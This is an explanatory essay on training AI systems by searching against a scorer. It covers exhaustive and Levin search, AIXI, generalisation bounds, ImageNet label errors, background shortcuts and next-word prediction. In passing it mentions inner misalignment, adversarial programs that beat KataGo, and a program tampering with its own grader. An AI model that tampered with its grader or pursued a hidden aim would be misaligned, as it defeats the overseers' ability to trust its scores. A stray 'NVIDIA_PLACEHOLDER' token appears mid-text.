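# Training AI systems by searching for a high score: feasibility and limits

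## What it means to train against a scorer

Machine learning is a way of getting a computer program by searching for it rather than writing it. Developers choose a large family of possible programs, decide how to score a program's performance on a task, and run an automatic procedure that looks for programs with high scores. Image recognisers, Go programs and chatbots were all made this way. How far the method can go, and whether enough search would find a system that handles images and language as well as people do, are questions about feasibility. Whether anyone should want to run such a system is a separate question about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what its designers intend.

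In *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra treats machine learning as search over programs. She prefers words like "search" and "select" to "learn" and "teach" because she thinks the process is more like natural selection than like a pupil learning at school. The *search space* is the set of all candidates the search may consider. A *candidate* is one complete system, such as a program or a particular setting of a neural network's weights (the adjustable numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine what the network computes). The *scorer* is a fixed function that takes a candidate and returns a number. For an image recogniser, the number might be the share of labelled photographs that the candidate labels correctly. The *search procedure* is the rule for picking which candidate to try next and which to keep. It can query the scorer but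 can't inspect how the scorer works. Each query is an *evaluation*, which uses whatever resources are needed to run and grade the candidate once.

### Tic-tac-toe by exhaustive search

Cotra gives the example of a person who plays tic-tac-toe badly and wants a program that plays it well. This person doesn't need to know any strategy, only the template for a player, which takes in the moves so far and returns a legal next move. Every way of filling in the template is a candidate, and at least one candidate must be strong. So the person can play all the candidates against each other and keep the one that wins most.

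A late position in the game is small enough to work through on paper. The cells are numbered 1 to 9, row by row. Crosses are on 3, 4 and 9, noughts are on 5, 6 and 8, and cells 1, 2 and 7 are free. It is crosses' turn. There are only three candidate ways to play crosses, one per free cell, because after noughts reply a single cell remains, leaving crosses no further choice. The scorer plays each candidate against both possible replies, for a total of three evaluations and six games.

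| Crosses play | Outcome of each reply by noughts | Games won | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | reply on 2: loss; reply on 7: win | 1 | 0 |
| Cell 2 | reply on 1: draw; reply on 7: win | 1 | +1 |
| Cell 7 | reply on 1: draw; reply on 2: loss | 0 | −1 |

Noughts are threatening to complete the middle column on cell 2, and only the candidate that plays there blocks them. A scorer that counts games won gives cells 1 and 2 the same score. Cotra's metric, which gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, gives them different scores. The search was exhaustive and error-free in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the scorer.

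Trying every possible player is impractical for the whole game of tic-tac-toe. *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees* (Lomont, 2024) counts only 5,478 distinct positions and 255,168 possible games, but the candidates are players, and a player is a table with one move for every position it might face. The side that moves first can face 2,423 positions, and multiplying the number of choices at each one gives a number of tables with 1,245 digits. Many of these tables play identically because they differ only at positions that the player's own earlier moves rule out. Merging the duplicates still leaves more than 10^24 players, and evaluating them all at a billion per second would take over thirty million years.

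Lomont nevertheless built an unbeatable player with a short program. It starts from finished games and works backwards, marking each position as won, drawn or lost according to the positions that can follow it. This takes one pass over a few thousand positions. It needs so little computation because the program uses the rules of the game, whereas a search against a scorer gets only a final number for each complete player. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, makes the same point about optimisation in general: the most pessimistic limits on search apply to methods that treat the thing they optimise as a black box, not to methods that exploit its structure.

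### What one evaluation yields

Optimisation theorists measure the difficulty of a search by the number of queries it needs. *Lectures on Optimization* (Chewi, 2026) defines the query complexity of a class of problems as the smallest number of queries with which some algorithm can get within a chosen tolerance of the best value on every problem in the class. The definition requires one algorithm to handle every problem because, for any single problem, an algorithm could simply output the right answer without making any queries. The count ignores computation between queries but depends on what a query returns. A zeroth-order oracle returns the value at the chosen point, which here is the score, and a first-order oracle also returns the gradient.

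Search procedures for AI systems fall into a rough order on this scale. Exhaustive enumeration sits at the bottom. It goes through the candidates one by one, and no score has any influence on what comes next. Random guessing makes equally little use of the scores, but it can stop at any time and it works in infinite search spaces, where enumeration cannot finish. (Fitting a straight line already has infinitely many candidates, as Cotra notes, since slope and intercept can be any real numbers.)

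Score-only local search starts from some candidate, makes small changes, and keeps a change if the score goes up. In Cotra's tic-tac-toe version, a random strategy plays a copy of itself with a handful of moves altered, and the winner becomes the new starting point. Evolution strategies, which perturb a network's weights at random and move towards the perturbations that scored well, belong to the same family. Methods of this kind can also work from comparisons alone. *Acceleration Exists!* (2024) studies an oracle that returns only which of two candidates is better. But a network with billions of weights has so many directions to move in that, according to Cotra, testing a decent sample of them takes too much computation.

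Reinforcement learning also uses the record of what the system did. When a tic-tac-toe player wins, a score-only search credits its entire table, including the entries for positions that never came up. Reinforcement learning can credit the moves the player made, in the positions where it made them. In one common form, the network assigns a probability to each possible action and picks one accordingly. The training program then works out how to change the weights to make the chosen actions more likely, and applies that change in proportion to how far the score beat the average. If the score fell below the average, it makes the opposite change. The program computes the slope from the network, so the scorer can be a black box that returns only "won" or "lost".

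Gradient descent also uses the slope of the score. For each weight, a training program calculates how the score would change if that weight increased slightly while the others stayed fixed. Together these numbers form the *gradient*, which points in the direction in weight space in which the score rises fastest. The program takes a small step that way and repeats. A network with d weights yields d slopes along with its one score, and efficient methods calculate all the slopes together. Cotra likens this to trying every possible direction at once. This only works if the scorer is differentiable, meaning that a small change in the weights produces a smooth, calculable change in the score. This is true of a smooth measure of error on a labelled photograph but not of a lost game of tic-tac-toe.

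More information per query does not guarantee that a search will need few queries, though. Chewi states a theorem about functions of d variables, each between 0 and 1, whose value changes by at most L times the largest change in any variable. To get within ε of the best value, any deterministic method that receives only scores needs at least ⌊L/(2ε)⌋^d queries. With L at 1 and ε at 0.05, a function of a hundred variables would need at least 10^100 queries, which is infeasible. Versions of the result hold for randomised methods and for methods that receive gradients, so gradients alone cannot explain why training works. The functions that arise in practice must be easier to optimise than the worst case. Theory explains well why gradient methods work on convex functions, where every local optimum is a global one. But the scores of neural networks are generally not convex, and Chewi says that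 gradient methods are the usual choice even for problems far outside the theory.

### How today's models are trained

Developers train current language models with gradients throughout, and add reinforcement learning near the end. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes a pipeline common to the leading models. Pretraining adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning does the same on examples of good answers to instructions. Reinforcement learning follows, and its scorer is either a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer, or a verifier, which checks an answer by rule.

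DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the V4 models, reports this sequence for its own systems: pretraining on more than 32 trillion tokens, then fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to produce specialists in separate fields, then further training that merges the specialists into one model. Its reinforcement learning method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt and shifts the weights towards those that scored above the group's average. For tasks that are hard to verify, according to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), the company uses a generative reward model, meaning a language model that does the judging. NVIDIA_PLACEHOLDER

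Cotra had sorted possible scorers in a similar way before these models existed, by whether they measure how closely a system matches what a person would do, how much a person would approve of what it does, or whether what it does works. Pretraining mostly uses the first kind of scorer, reward models are the second, and verifiers are the third. She expected imitation alone to produce only the kinds of insight people already have, and approval to allow more, since people can often recognise work they couldn't produce. Checking what works could also lead to strategies that nobody would have recognised as good beforehand.

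### Three distinctions

A fixed scorer gives the same candidate the same score throughout the search, apart from chance. A tic-tac-toe opponent that moves at random is fixed, but a copy of the current best player improves as the search goes on, so a late win is against a stronger opponent than an early one. Developers can likewise freeze a reward model and search against it, or periodically collect new human judgements on the system's latest outputs and retrain the model. Retraining can repair faults in the reward model that the search has begun to exploit. It also adds new human information during the search, so success with retraining is weak evidence about what a search against a fixed scorer would achieve.

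Searching over systems differs from searching over one system's outputs. In best-of-n sampling, a user draws n answers to a question from a finished model, scores each and keeps the best, without changing the model's weights. If each answer has a 1 per cent chance of being correct, a hundred independent draws will include at least one correct answer about 63 per cent of the time, and a verifier that recognises correct answers can pick it out. But each new question needs another hundred draws, and the scorer has to be available whenever anyone uses the model. Cotra's example of a mixed design is AlphaGo, the Go program, in which a trained network proposes moves and a hand-written search improves on them. GRPO also draws several answers to each question, but it uses their scores to change the weights, so it is a search over systems.

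The score can also differ from the intended goal, which is what the designers want from the system. In the endgame above, counting wins gave a blunder the same score as the correct move. Lomont's experiments contain a subtler example. He had two players that never lose, a full game tree and a much smaller table of moves, each play 100,000 games from either side against an opponent that moved at random. When moving second, the full tree won 77.6 per cent of its games and the small table won 85.1 per cent. When moving first, the tree won 96.8 per cent and the table 95.8 per cent. If the goal is a player that never loses, the two are equally good, but a scorer that counts wins against random play would rank the table higher when they move second and the tree higher when they move first.

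Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their programs won more than 99 per cent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and more than 77 per cent when it looked ahead far enough to be superhuman. The programs won by luring KataGo into serious blunders. They had never become good at Go, and human amateurs beat them easily. The search succeeded against its fixed scorer but would have failed as a way to produce a strong Go player. Over-optimisation occurs when further search raises the score after the intended goal has stopped improving.

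### Three questions about a high-scoring system

Training against a scorer raises two questions, whether the search space contains a high-scoring system and whether that system would do well on new inputs. For neural networks, the first is fairly easy to answer. Cotra cites a theorem that a large enough network, with the right weights, can represent virtually any function from one list of numbers to another. Doing well on new inputs takes more than a high score, because a system that had merely memorised the answers to the scorer's test would score perfectly and fail on anything new.

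A high-scoring model may exist even if finding it would take an impractical amount of computation. Unbeatable tic-tac-toe players exist, for example, but a search that enumerated every possible player would never finish. Cotra raises the same worry about networks that could do open-ended work such as policy analysis. The smallest adequate network might need a computer the size of Saturn, or a modest one might be enough but gradient descent would be astronomically unlikely to find its weights. She thought it plausible that neither is the case, a judgement about the computation required that no existence theorem could have supplied.

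A system that scores well may still be unsafe to use. Its score is evidence about how it behaves under the conditions of scoring. It may earn that score while pursuing an aim other than the one the scorer rewarded, which researchers call inner misalignment, and then act on that aim once conditions change. Safety may also differ between weaker and stronger systems. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* expresses a quite positive view of the alignment of current models and great worry about that of future ones.

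## Why an unlimited search would find a system that sees and speaks

With unlimited computing, a developer could score every candidate and keep the best one. The argument that this would produce a system good at both images and language has three premises: the search space contains such a system, the scorer ranks it above candidates that lack the ability, and the search reaches it. If the list of candidates is finite, unlimited computing guarantees that the search reaches every one. It does not improve the scorer's ranking, and the argument is most likely to fail there.

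### A finite list with a capable network on it

If a neural network has 31 million weights of 16 bits each, one complete setting of the weights is a string of 496 million bits, so there are 2^496,000,000 possible settings, or about 10^150,000,000. Because that number is finite, a program could in principle test every setting, which is all the argument requires. In practice the search would take far too long. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were a computer that tested 10^18 settings a second, the search would still take about 10^150,000,000 seconds, because dividing by their combined speed of 10^98 settings a second only subtracts 98 from the exponent.

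The best reason to think that some networks can see and speak is that gradient training has produced networks that do. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, list recent feats of AI systems. These include a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and the translation of a 500,000-line software project from one programming language to another in under two weeks. For images, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, report that ordinary networks label more than 99 per cent of CIFAR-10 correctly. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. (Slight changes to a photograph can still alter such a network's answer a great deal.)

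A search over every possible setting of a network's weights includes the setting that training found. But the network has to be big enough. The models behind the language results have billions of weights, so their success is not evidence that 31 million would be enough. With a trillion weights, there are about 10^(4.8 trillion) candidates, which is still a finite number. Some of the feats also took a lot of computation per run, so a scorer that tests for them would have to allow every candidate a similar amount.

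None of this is evidence that a score-only search would find a capable setting quickly. The success of gradient training shows that following the slopes leads to good settings, but not how many evaluations a search would need without them.

Mathematics offers an older argument for existence, the universal approximation theorem. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the original version, which George Cybenko proved. Let f be any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and let ε be any tolerance above zero. Then there is a network with one hidden layer, of the form

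φ(x) = w₁σ(a₁·x + b₁) + … + w_N σ(a_N·x + b_N) + c,

whose output is within ε of f(x) for every input in the set. Here σ is a fixed curved function, such as an S-shaped one, and N is the number of neurons. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, proved a similar result for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. So if seeing and speaking amount to a continuous function from inputs to outputs, some network comes as close to it as anyone likes.

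However, the theorem puts no limit on N and gives no method for finding the weights. The size of the network matters because a network of fixed size can give only some sets of answers. For example, there are 2^500,000,000 ways to answer one yes-or-no question about each of 500 million different photographs, but the 31-million-weight network has only 2^496,000,000 settings, so nearly all sets of answers have no setting that produces them. Whether a network of a particular size can see therefore has to be tested, and trained networks are better evidence about it than the theorem.

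Counting bits makes sense here because the number of weights can mislead. According to *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (2026), a network with a fixed number of weights can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy if the weights are real numbers with unlimited digits. All the information is then in the digits. Real computers round numbers, but Hwang and colleagues proved that rounding need not reduce expressive power. For most activation functions (the σ above) in practical use, and for any target function rounded to the computer's number format, some network reproduces the rounded function exactly on inputs between −1 and 1. Their result covers the common 16-bit formats, but *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) identifies broad classes of activation functions for which it fails.

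Rounding does limit what a single transformer can do if it must handle inputs of any length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer with a fixed number of bits per number can't spread its attention evenly over ever longer inputs. Its power falls to that of a class of shallow circuits that can't determine whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. This limit doesn't apply to a system that only has to handle inputs up to some maximum length, because the search space can include networks large enough for that length.

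Critics of the theorem accept most of this. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) grants that networks have enough capacity to represent intelligent behaviour, but objects that the theorem does not show that anyone could learn the right function, or even specify it. Unlimited computing answers the objection about learning when the list of candidates is finite, because the search can try them all. The objection about specifying the function still applies to the scorer.

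### The lookup table

Suppose the scorer is the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 10,000 photographs. A program that stores them all in a table with their labels gets full marks but can't label any other photograph. Each photograph takes up 3,072 bytes, so the table fits into about 31 megabytes, half the memory that the 31-million-weight network occupies. An exhaustive search over all programs of up to 62 megabytes, unlike a weak search, is certain to find this table, and would rank it above a real image recogniser that scored 99 per cent.

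Networks have the same problem. The test has 10,000 questions with ten possible answers each, so there are 10^10,000 possible answer sheets. On average, more than 10^149,000,000 of the 10^150,000,000 networks produce each answer sheet. Networks with the same answer sheet get the same score, even if they would answer differently on a new photograph.

One reply is to limit the length of the programs. If the limit is below the length of the shortest table, only a program that does something cleverer than memorising can get full marks. This assumes that a capable program is shorter than the shortest memoriser, which is doubtful for a small test. A table needs to store only the answers, which take up about 4 kilobytes, and a compact rule for telling the photographs apart. So the limit would have to be near 4 kilobytes, and few people would expect an image recogniser to fit into that. The assumption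 is easier to accept for a larger test, because storing arbitrary answers to 150 million ten-way questions takes about 62 megabytes, as much as the network's weights.

A developer could also keep all the programs as candidates and prefer the short, fast ones among those with perfect scores. Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, connect the preference for short programs with Occam's razor, and write of a "hope" that such programs will generalise better. Levin, in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, gives Ray Solomonoff's more formal version, in which the likelihood of each way of extending known data to new cases falls exponentially with the length of its shortest description. This assumes that whatever produced the data has a short description itself, which is plausible for the motion of planets but much less so for the names people give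 to things in photographs.

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, argue that past data can help most with new problems when the process behind the data is complex, and that simpler language models have generally been worse at such problems. Their argument is about the speed of solving checkable tasks, so it doesn't refute Solomonoff's rule for prediction, but it is a reason not to assume that the most capable system will be small. Preferring fast programs helps even less, since hardly anything is faster than looking up an answer. Preferring programs that are both short and fast requires deciding how many steps one bit of program length is worth, and some choices favour a lookup table.

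The usual remedy in machine learning is to test the winner on held-out inputs, which the search did not use. A table of the CIFAR-10 test answers would do no better than guessing on new photographs. This check works only while the new photographs stay out of the search. If a developer rejects the table and keeps searching until something passes, the held-out photographs become part of the scorer, and an exhaustive search will find a table that covers both sets. Passing the test is also little evidence of how a system will do on inputs of a different kind.

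With enough scoring examples the problem goes away without any preference for short programs. Suppose the scorer uses m examples, drawn independently from the same source as the inputs the system will meet later. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that a given candidate's score differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). Multiplying this by the number of candidates, 2^B, gives an upper limit on the chance that it happens to any of them. The limit becomes negligible once m is somewhat larger than

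B ln 2 / (2ε²).

For the 31-million-weight network, B is 496 million. If ε is one percentage point, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion examples. Each candidate's score is then almost certainly within one point of its true accuracy, so the winner is at most two points less accurate than the best network on the list. If ε is five points, 69 billion examples are enough.

These numbers are sufficient and may be far more than necessary, since trained networks do well on new inputs after training on far fewer examples. Text exists on this scale (DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion tokens), although neighbouring tokens are not independent draws. Labelling 1.7 trillion photographs by hand would take about 200 labels from every person alive. No number of examples helps if a program can tamper with its own grader.

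### Levin's universal search

Unlike a network of fixed size, which always finishes its calculation, a program may run for ever. A search that tried programs one at a time could get stuck on the first one that never stops. There are also infinitely many programs to try if their length is unlimited. Levin published a search method in 1973 that deals with both problems.

His search, as Schaul and Schmidhuber describe it, works in phases. In phase k it runs every program of at most k bits, and a program with l bits gets 2^(k−l) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 10-bit program gets one step, a 9-bit program gets two and a 4-bit program gets 64. After each run, the search checks whether the output solves the problem. If no output does, phase 11 adds the 11-bit programs and gives all the others twice as many steps as before. The programs are written in a code in which no program is the beginning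 of another, so phase k takes at most 2^k steps in total.

Suppose a program of l bits takes t steps to produce a correct answer and have it checked. The search succeeds no later than the first phase k in which 2^(k−l) is at least t. That phase takes fewer than 2 × 2^l × t steps, and all the earlier phases together take fewer than that, so the whole search takes fewer than 4 × 2^l × t steps. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives a bound of 2^l × t for a version that runs all the programs in parallel.

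The factor 2^l stays the same however large the problem becomes, and in that sense no other method can be more than a constant factor faster. But for a 50-bit program the constant is about 10^15, so if the program needs a million steps, a computer doing a billion steps a second might search for 36,000 years. A 500-bit program is only about as long as one line of text, yet Schmidhuber (2004), in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, remarks that constants beyond 2^500 make no sense within this universe.

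A program that contained all 31 million weights as they stand would have at least 496 million bits, which makes the constant as large as the full list of networks. Levin search might find a shorter route. Suppose the problem comes with training data, and a program that trains a network on them fits into 10 kilobytes. The constant is then 2^80,000, or about 10^24,000. Even if the training took 10^25 steps, that would only add 25 to the exponent. On these figures, Levin search would discover gradient training long before it came across the trained weights. (The scorer would have to use other examples, or a tiny program that copied the answers out of the training data would come first.)

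Researchers have reduced the constant by supplying the search with knowledge. Schaul and Schmidhuber give short codes to instructions that are likely to be useful. In a test on logic problems, their search was never more than three times slower than the better of the two solvers it combined. They note that the slowdown grows as the programming language becomes more general. Schmidhuber's program reused its solutions to earlier problems. After learning a simpler task, it solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with up to 30 disks, and what it had learned made the search 1,000 times faster.

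Levin is not convinced that the constants have to be huge. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping about in trees, yet people have proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so they must have some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. He admits that this is only a feeling and leaves the mathematical question open.

Levin search also needs a quick way to recognise a solution. For a system that sees and speaks, someone has to choose a pass mark, because a search through infinitely many programs can't rule out finding a better one later. The search stops at the first program to pass, which may be a lookup table if the table is short and fast enough. Hutter designed another search that takes at most about five times as long as the fastest provably correct program, plus terms with constants that he calls tremendous. It requires a formal definition of the problem. Saying what is in a photograph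 is a poorly specified problem, and Hutter says that his search doesn't help at all with those.

### AIXI and the limits of computation

A system that holds a conversation makes a series of choices, each of which affects what it hears next. AIXI, Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, covers this case. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number and plays the part of the score. It doesn't know what world it is in, so it considers every world that a program could simulate. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) states the definition compactly. Each possible environment ν gets a weight w(ν), and the weighted sum of their predictions is a mixture,

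ξ(e | a) = Σ w(ν) ν(e | a),

where a stands for the agent's actions and e for what it receives in return. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected total reward under this mixture, given everything that has happened so far. The weights are larger for environments with shorter programs.

A simplified example has only two possible environments. One has a 10-bit program and rewards the agent whenever it presses the left button. The other has a 12-bit program and rewards it for pressing the right button. Their weights are 2^−10 and 2^−12, so AIXI assigns the first four times the probability of the second and presses left. If no reward comes, AIXI rules out the first environment and presses right from then on. As actually defined, AIXI does this with infinitely many environments and plans many steps ahead.

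Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent gets a higher expected reward on average over all these environments with these weights, though another agent may do better in a particular one. The average also depends on the programming language used to measure length, which they concede may matter in practice.

No computer can run AIXI, however fast it is, because the mixture includes programs that never produce their next output, and no algorithm can identify all of them. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that for AIXI as Hutter originally defined it, no algorithm can even make successive guesses at the next action and eventually settle on the right one. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and no finite calculation can establish this in general. An algorithm can eventually settle on a nearly optimal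 action if long-run value is defined slightly differently, but nobody can tell when it has settled. According to Genewein and colleagues, brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computing for steady gains.

AIXI supports the argument less than its reputation suggests. It gives good reason to think that a reward could in principle guide competent behaviour in a very wide range of worlds, but it takes the reward as given and doesn't produce a system. The finite list of networks supports the conclusion better, because an exhaustive search of it would at least finish.

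### A laptop with no speed limit

In *what could one do with truly unlimited computational power*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a stranger leaves a laptop on someone's doorstep. The recipient can run any program at any finite number of calculations per second, and the output appears after one minute. The poster asks what to do with it.

One commenter suggests running every program shorter than some length X on the given inputs for a time Y, then keeping the one whose outputs come closest to the right ones. The computation required is proportional to Y × 2^X. With X at 496 million bits and Y at a million steps, the laptop's owner would have to enter a speed with about 150 million digits, which could be done with a 150-megabyte text file. AIXI could not run on this laptop at any setting, because it needs infinite computation and every setting is finite.

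The commenter claims only that this method works when there are inputs with known outputs to imitate. Another proposal in the discussion is to search for the shortest algorithm that gets near-perfect results on every machine-learning benchmark. If this proposal were taken literally and applied to CIFAR-10 alone, the search might well return something like the 4-kilobyte table. The commenter who suggested the search had first bet on superhuman AI within a day. The poster agreed that this would probably be possible, but asked which algorithm would do it and what the "win condition" would be. The poster suspects that a hugely enlarged version of the language model GPT-3 would only imitate its training data.

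The poster concludes that some of the most important problems would still take a lot of physical fieldwork and careful thought about how to specify the solution. For instance, the laptop can't compute what happens inside a human cell unless someone finds out what the cell is made of. Another forum post, *Asking Precise Questions*, describes a similar box, which finds the input that scores best on any scoring program. Its owner can't ask for a program that plays Go well, but can ask for one that beats a particular Go program, even with a handicap of nine stones. A program that beats a particular opponent may still play badly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, but lost to amateurs.

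To find a system that sees and speaks, the laptop's owner would need images and text from the world and a rule for deciding which answers are good. Calculating faster would not let the laptop produce either.

### What the argument establishes

A search that tries every network on a finite list will eventually end. If the list includes the weights of a network that gradient training has already made capable, and the scorer grades every candidate on enough independent examples, the winner will almost certainly be nearly as accurate as the best network on the list. Accuracy here means agreement with the scorer's answers on inputs from the same source as the examples. The winner will be able to see and use language well if matching those answers requires it.

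The search is guaranteed to succeed because it tries everything on the list, so it may have to evaluate every entry. To guarantee success with fewer evaluations, a search has to exploit some pattern in the scores that the argument doesn't assume, such as a tendency for networks with similar weights to score alike.

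## What a scorer can measure in images and in language

An exhaustive search returns the system that scores highest, so what that system excels at depends on what the scorer measures. For images, developers mostly count correct labels. For language, they use several scorers, which favour different systems. A scorer may measure how well a system predicts what people wrote, how closely it matches a reference text, how much it pleases a judge or how often it reaches the right answer.

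### Accuracy on labelled photographs

The most widely reported accuracy figure for image recognisers comes from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Its validation set has 50,000 photographs with one label each. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 using trained annotators who could consult AI models' predictions. They found that about 12 per cent of the original labels are wrong, a third of the photographs show objects from more than one class, and 3.8 per cent show nothing from any class.

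In one photograph with the label "computer mouse", annotators also found a desk, a keyboard, a mobile phone and a T-shirt. A system that answers "desk" is right but gets no credit. The label usually depended on the search query that had retrieved the photograph. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators who judged each possible label separately chose another label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40 per cent of images.

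Of the 48,114 photographs that have a valid class, 4,150 have a wrong old label, so a system that gave only correct answers could score at most 91.4 per cent on the old labels. EVA-02, the best network that Volkov and colleagues tested, scores 91.33 per cent. On the new labels, which accept any object that is really there, it scores 91.38 per cent, so it still gets about 4,100 photographs wrong. It makes up the difference on the old labels by repeating their mistakes. The published breakdown implies that it gives the wrong old label for at least 1,370 of the 4,150 mislabelled photographs, presumably because it learned the same kinds of mistakes from ImageNet's training labels. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, scores 72.54 per cent on the old labels and 77.64 per cent on the new ones. A search for a high score on the old labels would favour a system that had learned the labellers'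 errors, and adding more photographs labelled in the same way would not correct this.

Nobody has an exact set of labels to use instead. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) first estimated ImageNet's error rate at 6 per cent, then revised it to closer to 20 per cent after an expert review. Volkov and colleagues' annotators were not specialists in snakes or dog breeds. In an earlier study, the annotators reviewed difficult images on which they disagreed with the model GPT-4o, and about half the time they accepted its answer or added it to their own.

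Choosing harder photographs makes the problem of wrong labels worse. ImageNet-Hard collects images that models fail on, and a model is also marked wrong when it gives the right answer for a mislabelled image. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36 per cent of ImageNet-Hard's images have a wrong label.

### Reading the background

A system can also give the correct label for the wrong reason. In *shortcut learning*, it relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the data but isn't what the designers wanted it to recognise. The background of a photograph is a common shortcut.

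In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. They removed the objects and trained networks on the backgrounds alone. These networks labelled 40 to 50 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 11 per cent for random guessing.

They then tested normally trained networks on objects cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds. One network scored 96.3 per cent on the original photographs, 89.9 per cent when the new background came from another photograph of the same class, and 75.6 per cent when it came from a random class. Both pasted versions were made the same way, so the 14-point gap between them comes from the background's class. For 87.5 per cent of the objects, they could find a background that made the network classify the image as the background's class instead of the object's.

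Training on objects with random backgrounds largely stopped the network from relying on backgrounds. Accuracy on randomly pasted objects rose by 17.3 points, and the network did barely better than chance on backgrounds alone. But it did worse on the original photographs, so a search that scored networks on those photographs would select the one that relies on backgrounds. Scoring on held-out photographs from the same source wouldn't help, because dogs stand on lawns in those too.

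Whether this counts as a fault depends on the use. People also use context to recognise things, and a blurred shape on water probably is a boat. Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate networks tended to depend less on backgrounds. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that models now rely mainly on the object, although removing its natural surroundings still lowers their scores by about 12 to 16 points. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images and found that even the best also relied often on misleading cues. Further training on synthetic examples reduced this reliance but lowered the models' overall performance.

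### What next-word prediction rewards

Pretraining scores a language model by its *log loss*. If the model gives a text x the probability q(x), its loss on x is log(1/q(x)), measured in bits when the logarithm has base 2. The model predicts one token at a time, and the probability of the text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the losses on the tokens add up to the loss on the whole text.

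Let p(x) be the probability that the source of the texts produces x. *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) gives the short derivation that splits the expected loss in two:

Σ p(x) log(1/q(x)) = Σ p(x) log(1/p(x)) + Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)).

The first term on the right is the *entropy* of the source, which does not depend on the model. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the model from the source, which is never negative because ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t. With natural logarithms, minus the divergence is Σ p(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)), which is at most Σ p(x)(q(x)/p(x) − 1). That sum is at most 1 − 1 = 0, and the divergence is zero only if q and p are the same for every text.

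Suppose a source continues "the cat sat on the" with "mat" half the time and with "sofa" and "floor" a quarter of the time each. Its entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. A model that swaps the probabilities of "mat" and "sofa" has an expected loss of 1.75 bits, so its divergence is 1.75 − 1.5 = 0.25 bits. Although "mat" is the best single guess, a model that gives it a probability of 1 has an infinite expected loss, because the source sometimes produces a word to which the model gives a probability of 0.

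The best possible log loss therefore means perfect imitation of the source, including its hesitations and errors. The loss alone doesn't show how close a model is to this because, as *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out, nobody can tell how much of it is the entropy of language and how much is the model's own shortfall. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses the lowest loss among many models, about 0.71 bits per byte of text, as a rough estimate of the entropy, but the true entropy could be lower.

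### Whether an imitator can surpass its authors

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of a model trained to reason, claims that copying human reasoning caps a model's performance at the level of the human examples. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for the case where several experts contribute to the training data and each is equally likely to have answered any given question. A model that imitates them perfectly answers like an expert picked at random, so the average quality of its answers is the average over the experts, which can't exceed that of the best one.

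The assumption about who answers which questions matters a lot. In real text, chemists write most of the chemistry and lawyers most of the law. A perfect imitator of that text would be about as good as the chemists at chemistry and the lawyers at law. On a broad enough exam, it could outscore every individual writer while knowing only things that at least one of them knew.

An imitator can also outperform its sources if its users stop asking for pure imitation. Suppose many chess players each find the best move in a position 40 per cent of the time and otherwise play one of many different bad moves. A perfect imitator also finds the best move 40 per cent of the time, but a user who always takes its most probable move gets the best one every time. Lowering the *temperature* setting shifts probability towards the most likely outputs and has nearly the same effect. Zhang and colleagues show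 that this amounts to a majority vote among the experts being imitated.

They tested this with small transformers trained on records of online chess games. At a temperature near zero, a network trained only on players rated up to 1000 and another trained on players rated up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. A third, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass its data, which the researchers attribute to a lack of diversity in that data. A vote cancels out mistakes that differ from player to player, but not mistakes that most players share. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this effect skill denoising and add two other ways a model can surpass its data, skill selection and skill generalisation. They also find that diverse data helps.

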